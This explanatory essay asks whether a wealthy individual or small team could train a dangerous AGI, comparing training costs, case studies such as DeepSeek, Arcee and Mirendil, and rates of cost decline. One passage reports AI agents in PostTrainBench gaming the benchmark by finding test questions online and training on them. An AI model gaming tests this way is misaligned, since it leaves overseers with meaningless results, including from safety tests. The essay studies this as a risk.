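# Could a wealthy individual or a small group train a dangerous AGI, or would they buy access to one instead?

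## What does the question mean, and what are the ways to obtain a powerful AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Discussion of its dangers mostly concerns a few large companies and governments, since they control most of the computers that train the strongest models. Another worry is that a wealthy individual or a small team could train an AGI without being bound by whatever rules and safety practices the large laboratories have. Some argue that a rich person who wants an AI's help will buy a safe, standardised product from a vendor instead. Others reply that training keeps getting cheaper, that anyone can already download capable models, and that some people want things no vendor would sell them.

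### Where the question comes from

Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short post for the research group AI Impacts, described a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thought this particularly likely under four conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software holds progress back more than compute does (compute is the processing power used to train or run a model).
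- The compute within reach of individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, so nobody gets a considerable lead. Their security may be poor, or someone may go as far as extortion to get the information.

She added a related case, in which somebody builds a safe AGI first but it cannot protect people from the unsafe ones that soon follow. Her reasons came from machine learning in 2020, when large organisations made most of the advances, smaller teams soon reproduced them with dramatically fewer resources, and a laboratory that stopped publishing risked losing recruits. She was tentative about all this, and unsure whether the scenario differed enough from others to deserve separate attention.

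The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is too expensive for the very large number of people Bergal had in mind, but not for a billionaire, and one builder may be enough if the system is dangerous enough. Secrecy matters less than she supposed, because some developers now publish their trained models. Bergal also wrote only about who could build an AGI, not about who would bother to if a vendor sold something similar. Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a range of services is relevant to that second question.

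### Dangerous AGI and its two kinds of builder

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They give it the kinds of test that psychologists give people and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100%. This standard is lower than matching skilled workers in every field, but a system has to meet it across the whole range of mental abilities, and the systems of 2024 and 2025 did not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes those systems' abilities as jagged, with high proficiency in knowledge and critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and several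 others, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

This disagreement matters less than it might for the question of private builders. A dangerous AGI is one that could cause mass harm, and a system with uneven abilities might be able to do that well before it counted as AGI. It could score poorly on memory and still be excellent at breaking into power grids. The ability to act independently matters more, but the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves it out. That ability is much more relevant to one source of harm than to the other.

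An AI system could cause mass harm because its builder directs it to. It could also do so by acting against its builder's intentions, which requires that it can act without a person operating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these cases separately. It lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and "loss of control", in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, under malfunctions.

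These harms also come from different kinds of builders. A careless builder wants a useful AGI but does too little to make it safe. For example, the owner of a trading firm might skip six months of testing to sooner have an AGI that can do the work of a thousand analysts. A malicious builder wants to use an AGI to do harm or seize power.

The debate often merges malicious and careless builders, and then applies arguments about one to the other. The claim that anyone with enough money would rather buy than build is plausible for a trading firm, which has no interest in building for its own sake and will take a cheaper product with the safety work already done. It is much less plausible for someone planning a massacre, because a vendor that understood the order would refuse it, however good its service was. Similarly, the fact that very few people want mass death is some comfort about malicious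 builders but none about careless ones, who could be numerous and quite ordinary. Cheap, public safety techniques would help a careless builder, but they might only make a malicious builder's weapon more obedient.

### How developers make a model, and what it takes to run one

A modern AI model is a network that turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the network receives text and code cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base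 model, which holds a great deal of information and continues whatever text it receives, but does not reliably answer questions or decline to.

The model learns those habits in post-training. Developers usually train it first on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. A cheaper method, distillation, trains the model on the outputs of a stronger one. The model also learns to refuse some requests during post-training, so anyone who holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

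Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) spent most of their time on the chips pretraining Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the company Arcee AI. Their *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes the post-training that followed as relatively light. Even so, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44% before post-training to 63% afterwards. The test conditions may have differed, so the gap is only a rough sign of what post-training adds.

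Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change its weights and takes far less hardware. Pretraining used 2,048 chips, whereas Sirovatka and colleagues measured the model's speed in use on a single server with eight. Inference takes more chips if the model reasons at length before each answer, or if its owner wants thousands of copies running at once. Developers also add software that lets models browse the web, operate a computer and pursue a goal over many steps. A model combined with such software is called an AI agent, and most worries about loss of control are about agents.

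### Buying, downloading and training

Buying means paying for API access, which lets the buyer use a model that stays on the provider's computers. The buyer decides what to ask and can build software around the answers, as a company does when it uses another firm's model to run its customer-service chatbot. The provider controls the rest. It can monitor requests, refuse some of them, replace the model or close the account, so a buyer who relies on one provider can lose the whole capability within hours.

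An actor who downloads an open-weight model can run it on any suitable hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it, and train it further for any purpose. The developer cannot recall the copy, but others can still withhold the next version and any chips the actor rents. Advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The actor also depends on the developer's pretraining, including its choices about what to leave out of the data.

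Training from scratch gives the builder the most control, including over the data, the goals and whether to add safeguards. But a large run takes weeks or months and depends throughout on chips and electricity that usually belong to someone else, who can withdraw them. Arcee relied on several outsiders to train Trinity Large: the company Prime Intellect managed the cluster, another company prepared the data, and stronger models generated some of the post-training examples. Once a run is over, the builder is in the same position as someone who has downloaded a model. Nobody can take the weights back remotely, and only the hardware needed to run them is still vulnerable.

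A fourth route is to steal the weights from their developer. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) counts such theft as a serious incident that providers of models with "systemic risk" must report.

The word "train" can mean pretraining a model from scratch or adapting a downloaded one, which is only the last and cheapest part of training. The claim that no individual could train an AGI may therefore be true only of pretraining, in which case an individual could still produce a dangerous AGI by adapting a downloaded model.

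### The size of a training run

Only the builder from scratch has to pay for the whole of pretraining. The usual measure of its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a rule of thumb gives it from two figures that developers often publish:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass through the network, each parameter is used in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, adding four more.

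Trinity Large needs a refinement, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many sub-networks, the "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Of its 400 billion parameters, 13 billion are active for any one token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts only the active ones. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

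6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Had one used all 400 billion parameters, the answer would have been some thirty times too high.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds each ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. Epoch AI says this share is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. The European Commission calculates, for example, that a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s would use 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at half of peak speed. On the same assumption, Trinity Large would have needed about 750,000 H100-hours, though it actually ran on newer chips.

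These totals are best read as a minimum for a newcomer's budget. Several of Trinity Large's early runs went wrong, and the rule counts only the run that worked. It also leaves out the compute that the data company, DatologyAI, used to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. By contrast, the Commission's guidelines count compute used to generate synthetic data towards the legal threshold for systemic risk, unless the data is publicly accessible. They exclude exploratory research and the compute used to train the stronger model in a distillation.

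A training run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is modest by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 75 times as much. That ratio is a poor measure of how far apart two models are in ability. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in efficiently used compute lowered the model's prediction error by only about 11%, and nobody can reliably convert such a figure into skill at a real task. Recent improvements have also come increasingly from post-training and from longer computation at the time of use, which pretraining totals don't include.

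## What does training cost, and what have rich individuals and small teams built?

Training a small language model can cost about as much as buying a laptop. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model of 3.8 billion parameters that Vergnes trained alone, in 43 hours, on eight rented Nvidia B200 chips. It scored 0.384 on CORE, which combines several standard language tests, against 0.2565 for OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for his run, nearly 900 times less than for Trinity Large. A model of that size isn't dangerous. The $998 covers only the rental of 344 chip-hours at about $2.90 each. It doesn't include the evenings Vergnes spent writing the code or the graphics card he debugged it on before moving to the rented chips.

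Prices for larger models need more care, because companies and journalists use the word "cost" for quite different things.

### What a training budget pays for

Headline prices usually cover only the final run, meaning the chip-hours used to train the model that the developer kept. The experiments leading up to it can cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments and other research rather than the final runs of models it released. Arcee had less to spend, but it still pretrained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, partly to test its data and methods before training Trinity Large. By the same formula, the two smaller models together took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, almost a fifth as much as Trinity Large.

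Some runs also fail, and the reason can be hard to find. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, by the podcast host Patel, gives a second-hand account of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training reportedly went badly at first because the chips added up their results in a low-precision number format. Large numbers in such a format are so far apart that adding 1 to a big running total can leave it unchanged, so the sum of thousands of small corrections comes out much too low. Patel's informant expected new faults of this sort to appear at each new scale. If that's right, a team can't protect itself just by learning the known mistakes.

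The reported cost of training a model rarely includes the cost of working out the method. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the coding-AI company Magic claims to have matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight base model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, and estimates the compute cost at about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, for about $4 million, beat every publicly available base model at predicting text. Both results come from Magic's own tests. The costs may be accurate for the two runs, but Magic also writes that it had been compounding improvements to its recipe for some time, and the $0.5 million doesn't include that work. Another builder would need to rediscover the recipe or hire somebody who knows it.

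Data can be nearly free if the developer uses public web pages and code, but Arcee had another company, DatologyAI, prepare its data. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total training cost of a handful of well-known models, including GPT-4.

In the same study, the hardware and electricity for training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, if the chips' purchase price is spread over their working life and only the run's share is counted. Buying all the hardware cost about $800 million. A newcomer who can rent chips pays closer to $40 million, plus the cloud company's profit. One who must own the cluster, perhaps because no cloud company will accept the job, needs about $800 million.

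### One run or a whole laboratory

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. This covers the computing for the model itself, but not salaries or earlier experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly puts the cost of a leading system at "hundreds of millions of dollars", and newer frontier models have probably cost more.

Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in its 2025 list. On paper, each of them could pay for one run of this size, though the run might fail. The least rich would spend half their wealth on that single attempt, and most billionaires would first need to sell shares in their own companies because few hold that much cash.

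Staying at the frontier costs much more than a single training run, because each model soon falls behind and the laboratory has to pay for the next one. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI was losing about $1 billion a month, a figure Musk rejected. If it was roughly right, a person with $20 billion could have funded such a laboratory for less than two years. Fifteen people on Forbes's list had more than $100 billion. At the same rate, $100 billion would have lasted about eight years if the owner could sell all his assets at full price and costs stopped rising, neither of which is likely.

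So a few thousand people could buy one training run at 2025 prices, and perhaps a dozen or two could pay for a frontier laboratory by themselves. Many more could afford a smaller project. The advisory firm Henley & Partners estimated that about 29,000 people were worth at least $100 million in 2024, and Arcee's whole budget for Trinity Large was about $20 million. Whether this larger group matters depends on what $20 million buys, which is easier to judge from actual projects than from arithmetic.

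### xAI: a rich founder and other people's money

Elon Musk is the obvious example of a wealthy individual who set out to build AGI. He launched xAI in July 2023 with a team of twelve, himself included. The next year the company installed 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, which it says took 122 days, and then doubled the number. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about two years after xAI's launch, it led the index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks.

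Musk used money from outside investors and his other companies to do this. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, $10 billion in July 2025 (half of it debt) and $20 billion in January 2026. Its announcements name investment firms and sovereign wealth funds, but they don't give the amount that Musk invested himself. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion, and Tesla disclosed an investment of the same size the following January. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026, after which it makes little sense to distinguish between the sources of funding.

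Outsiders probably paid for most of xAI, even though its founder was the richest person in the world. His wealth mattered indirectly, because investors will entrust billions to a man with his record and suppliers will take his orders seriously. Very few others could raise $42 billion on the same terms.

xAI also did not remain a small group. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that it had dismissed about 500 people who labelled training data, so one round of dismissals involved many more people than Arcee employed in total. For someone who wants to build an AGI quietly, xAI is a poor model. But the number of employees and investors is not much of a safeguard against a careless builder, because Musk kept control of the company throughout and could decide how much testing to do.

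### DeepSeek: what $5.6 million paid for

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek in 2023. His fund, High-Flyer, used machine learning to trade and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until its best-known models were out, so the company had no outside investors in its early years.

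In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Its technical report gave the training cost as $5.576 million. Much of the press took this to be the cost of building the model, and some commentators concluded that American labs had been wasting money.

DeepSeek's report explained the cost more clearly than the coverage did. DeepSeek's engineers multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, although the company used its own chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. The report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. The total also excludes the purchase of the 2,048 H800s used for training and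 the salaries of staff, and the report lists roughly 200 contributors.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and the machines presumably served other purposes, including trading, so the figure is not a good estimate of what V3 cost. The true cost lies between the two numbers, which differ by a factor of almost 300. Given what the V3 report excludes, I think the true cost is well above the lower number.

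V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the formula, two and a half times as much as Trinity Large. It came close to the best American models that answered without reasoning at length. A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed about four months earlier. DeepSeek is the closest example here of a rich individual reaching the frontier with his own firm's money. Liang told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

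### Arcee: a frontier-style model for $20 million

Arcee had about 30 employees, no billionaire and no stock of chips. Its chief executive told TechCrunch that it had raised about $50 million in all. The company says it spent about $20 million on the Trinity effort, including salaries and data as well as compute, which makes its cost figure far more complete than DeepSeek's.

The final run lasted 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 1.6 million chip-hours. At the $2.90 per chip-hour that Vergnes paid for the slightly older B200, the run would cost about $4.7 million. Arcee surely paid more, because its chips were newer and a large cluster needs fast connections between machines, but even at twice that price the final run would be less than half of the $20 million. If Arcee had counted only the final run, as DeepSeek did, it could have advertised Trinity Large as a model that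 cost $5 to 10 million.

The run averaged about a tenth of the B300's peak speed, calculated by dividing 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the chip-hours. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical of large runs. The gap is partly because the formula leaves out some of the arithmetic and because models with many experts spend much of their time moving data. The chips were also new, and Sirovatka and colleagues report recurrent hardware faults, which firmware updates gradually reduced, and an alarm that went off whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step. Early versions of the software they used did not fully support the B300 and later ones ran slowly on it, so the team used a binary search, halving the range of versions with each test, to find one that worked well.

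The engineers made other decisions under time pressure. They worried that long documents were spanning too many consecutive batches, which makes training less stable. They wrote a new component that shuffled pieces of many documents together, and it worked so well in small tests that they added it to the main run before the last phase instead of saving it for the next model. This was risky because a fault could have spoiled weeks of expensive training, but it worked, and the variation from step to step fell by a factor of 2.4. DatologyAI had prepared 20 trillion tokens, and the run used 17 trillion of them.

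The count of thirty employees also leaves out some of the people involved. The report lists 23 individual authors, seven of them from Prime Intellect, plus the DatologyAI team as a group. Arcee bought expertise that a larger laboratory would have had on staff. This works well for a company with an ordinary product, but a malicious builder would have to explain the project to two other firms or lie to them.

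Trinity Large was well behind the frontier when Arcee released it in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which was already six months old, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 380 times as much as Trinity Large. Trinity Large Preview scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, while Google had reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro two months earlier. Arcee's model had only had light post-training and did not reason at length before answering, so some of the gap in scores would have been fairly cheap to close, but closing the gap in compute would have been expensive.

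### Mirendil: one researcher and many agents

Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up, used even fewer people. It reported in October 2026 that one researcher, working with AI agents, had pretrained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million in compute (Mirendil, 2026). The model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 and 500 billion parameters.

The most detailed account of the project from outside the company is *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. The researcher started with an empty code repository and chose not to use an existing pretraining framework, only general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, with some popular open-source projects for reference. Arcee, by contrast, adapted a framework others had written. Mirendil's data came from public sources such as GitHub and the web, and the company says it did not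 buy data, generate data or distil from another model. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures, while the researcher decided what to try, which results to trust and when to step in.

The $10 million figure covers more than DeepSeek's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), it covers the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final run. It includes only compute costs, so it leaves out the researcher's pay and whatever the rest of the company contributed.

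The evidence of quality comes from Mirendil's own test, which measured how well several models predicted the code in seven outside repositories. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明* (杨, 2026) reports that these repositories were not used in the training. The score is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the real code, so lower is better. Mirendil-Base came second with an average of 0.222, behind Kimi K3 at 0.193 and ahead of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nemotron-550B-Base.

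Coming second is less impressive than it sounds because, as 字母榜 points out, post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at plain prediction. Kimi K3 won despite post-training, so its real lead is probably larger than the scores suggest. The comparison with the DeepSeek and Nemotron models is fairer, since both are base models too. But the list contains none of the leading proprietary models, and predicting the next piece of code is not the same skill as fixing a fault in a large program. A general AI would also need many abilities that a coding model lacks. If the company's account is accurate, the result is strong evidence that one person can direct a large pretraining run, but much weaker evidence of how far the model is from the frontier.

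The researcher wasn't really alone, either, and had expert colleagues. Mirendil had about 20 people at the time, who had come from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One founder, Behnam Neyshabur, had led a team at Anthropic that worked on an AI scientist, and the other, Harsh Mehta, had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) reported in June that the company had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, so the researcher could afford a failed run. It would be more telling if a capable engineer without that background managed the same thing, and 字母榜 also doubts that the method will transfer easily to other people.

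Mirendil says that its own models will partly build the next one, which implies that the agents working on this one ran mostly on other developers' models. If the researcher used those models through an API, building an independent model depended for months on a vendor that could have closed the account. Agents running on open-weight models would avoid this dependence but would probably be less capable.

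By November the company had post-trained Mirendil-Base into a model called Fern and raised another $1 billion, at a valuation that The Wall Street Journal put at $5 billion. Two larger versions of the base model were already in training in October, one 80% complete and the other 19%. The largest is to have between 2 and 10 trillion parameters. Mirendil's $10 million does not cover either of these larger models, and raising $1 billion suggests the company did not think $10 million was enough to compete.

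### How far agents can replace staff

If agents can do the work of a pretraining team, developers can spend less on salaries, which made up a third or more of GPT-4's cost, though some of the money moves to compute. Developers also avoid spending years assembling such a team. Mirendil's project is the best example so far, but it is only one project, and the company has a commercial interest in the idea. Lor, its platform for running research agents, was in private beta when the company announced the $1 billion.

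Other evidence on agents is more mixed. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collected estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a factor of around 4, and a METR survey gives around 2. Both figures rest on researchers' own reports, and the people who gathered them attached strong warnings. Anthropic also found that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code, but METR notes that lines of code are hard to translate into research progress. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the model, four thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. A tool that makes a team two to four times as productive might let 10 people do the work of 30, but it would not let one person do that work unless pretraining suits agents unusually well.

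Much of pretraining is engineering with a clear measure of success, which is whether the prediction error falls. Post-training has vaguer goals, and agents have done worse at it. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes PostTrainBench, in which agents try to improve base models without human help. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with an average of 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for human teams working with the same models. These results date from March 2026. Scores had been rising quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous September, so later agents have probably narrowed the gap with human teams.

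Some agents raised their scores in ways that are more worrying for a lone builder. They found the test questions online and trained on them, or wrote the benchmark's problems into the training data. A supervisor who looked only at the score would conclude that the model had improved, though someone with experience might notice that the gain was suspiciously large and check. A careless builder who relies on agents could therefore end up with test results that mean very little, including those from any safety tests the agents ran.

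### The constraint that binds now

At the frontier, the main constraint is still money for chips and electricity. Skilled people are also scarce, but they tend to go where the funding is, and investors are quick to fund people with the right record. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left the company in August 2026 and founded Discovery Loop with three well-known colleagues. UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* puts its staff at 43. The company says it has already run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which agents worked on improving its models and infrastructure. Nobody knows yet whether $1.2 billion and 43 people are enough to catch up with laboratories that spend more than that in a few months.

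Chips can also be a constraint for people who have the money but can't buy or rent them freely. Liang had money and good engineers, and still named the embargo as his main difficulty. An American or European with $20 million faces no such obstacle, and Arcee, a company few people had heard of, got 2,048 of the newest chips through a partner. Data seems to be the weakest constraint at this level. Mirendil used only public material for its coding model, though a general model needs a wider range of text, and Arcee paid for a lot of synthetic data.

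Below the frontier, money no longer holds a very rich person back. Tens of thousands of people could afford to train a model like Trinity Large, but only a handful of small teams have done so. Lack of interest explains some of this, and most of the rest comes from a lack of judgement about which experiment to run next, which result to distrust and when to stop a run that is going wrong. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes what commonly happens without that judgement. A team gets 100 H100s for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily, gathers whatever data is at hand, and six months later has a model that nobody uses.

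Mirendil reaches a similar conclusion, that the bottleneck has moved from team size to compute, data and the judgement of the person directing the agents. A rich, careless builder can hire that person for a high salary, and hundreds of people now have suitable experience. Hiring is harder for a malicious builder, because each recruit might refuse or tell someone about the project. That risk is much smaller if the project needs one specialist instead of 30 and two partner firms, and there is no such risk if the builder is that specialist.

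## How quickly does a given capability become affordable?

A builder who can't pay for a frontier run today can wait for the price to fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell 3.8-fold each year. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that, which would mean the cost fell 3.2-fold each year.

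Some forecasters expect this to continue. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of any given capability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, the best models of 2024 would cost as much as a family car by 2029. Kembery warns that progress may hit unforeseen limits.

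### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues break the process into two steps. Money buys arithmetic operations, at a rate that depends on chip prices, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms. In their notation:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance p. Both conversions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year (the performance effect), which helps the largest spenders as much as anyone.

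Their main diagram applies this to three actors with fixed budgets: a large compute investor, a "secondary actor" such as a smaller AI company, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold, which none of the three can reach at the start. After one round of improvements, the large investor passes the threshold, while the other two have better models but still fall short. The secondary actor passes it after the second round and the individual after the third. By then the large investor is far above the threshold and has probably found new capabilities that the others lack.

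The diagram is based on the assumptions that budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods, and actors use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop all three later in the paper. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and now publish less about their methods, so their lead is larger than the diagram shows. But a follower who downloads or steals a model doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper.

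### A formula for the wait

Suppose that a capability costs C today and that its cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C/gᵗ. An actor with budget B can afford it when that equals B, which gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a training run costs $500 million, about the cost of Grok 4, and the budget is $10 million, about what Mirendil spent on compute, the ratio C/B is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.91. If costs fall threefold a year, the wait is 3.91/1.10, or about 3.6 years. If they fall 60-fold a year, the wait is just under one year. Published estimates cover that whole range.

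Errors in C or B change the wait much less than errors in g. If the run really cost $1 billion, the wait grows by less than eight months at g = 3 and by two months at g = 60. It grows by the same amount if half of the $10 million goes to staff and experiments, as more than half of Arcee's budget probably did.

The formula applies to one fixed capability, but the frontier keeps moving. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, the cost of a leading training run rose roughly 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a follower with a fixed budget needs about 1.85 years to cover each year of frontier progress if g is 3, and about 1.35 years if g is 16. In both cases he eventually reaches every level, but he falls further behind the leaders each year.

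### Where the estimates of g come from

The lowest of the main estimates comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error L falls as a model gets more parameters N and more training tokens D:

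L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

The other letters are constants. The study then counts each parameter and each token for more every year, as if later models were larger and had more data than they did. The growth rate that best fitted the 231 results implied that the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three. Rounding shortens the wait in the example by almost five months.

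This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But developers with better methods may also spend more on compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate in the fit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers on the 2024 study, reports Parker Whitfill's calculation that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

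In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured ability more broadly, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They assumed that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. On average k was 0.168, and among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would mean multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

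The weakest input is k, which is based on only 12 models. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it produce large errors in g. The Llama 2 family alone implies that costs fall fourfold each year, Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and estimates across the families range from 1 to 50. At the bottom of that range, costs don't fall, so the follower can never afford the capability.

The highest estimate, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls nearly 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Scher used a simpler method. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, he found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than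 any before. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how much the compute fell each year. The median across scores was 16-fold, and the figure of nearly 60-fold is an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data.

The individual slopes ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest came from a score that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute, too soon for better algorithms to plausibly explain the difference. A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes any later model look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the headline weighted average dropped to 44-fold a year, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

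Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which reduces the training compute needed but uses more compute when the model runs. For all these reasons, Scher's figures overestimate how much a follower saves. His overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. When he asked his critic to forecast how much less compute it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later, the critic said about 13-fold.

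| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Wait, $500 million to $10 million | Wait across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 3.6 years | 2.1 to 6.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.2 years | 1 year to never |
| Epoch AI's essay, best guess | 10-fold | 1.7 years | 1 to 5.6 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.4 years | not given |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | just under 1 year | not given |

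The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and judges models by how well they predict text. Scher counts anything that lets a later model match an earlier one with less training compute, including better post-training and learning from a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that estimates also depend on how hard the target is. Algorithmic gains look small when older methods could reach the target with a modest amount of extra compute, and huge when those methods might have needed almost unlimited compute.

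Scher's approach fits the question best because a private builder copying a capability that somebody else has already demonstrated is in the situation he studied, but his numbers are the noisiest. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50, is a reasonable compromise. At that rate, the wait in the example is a little under two years, though five years is quite possible.

### Gains that depend on scale

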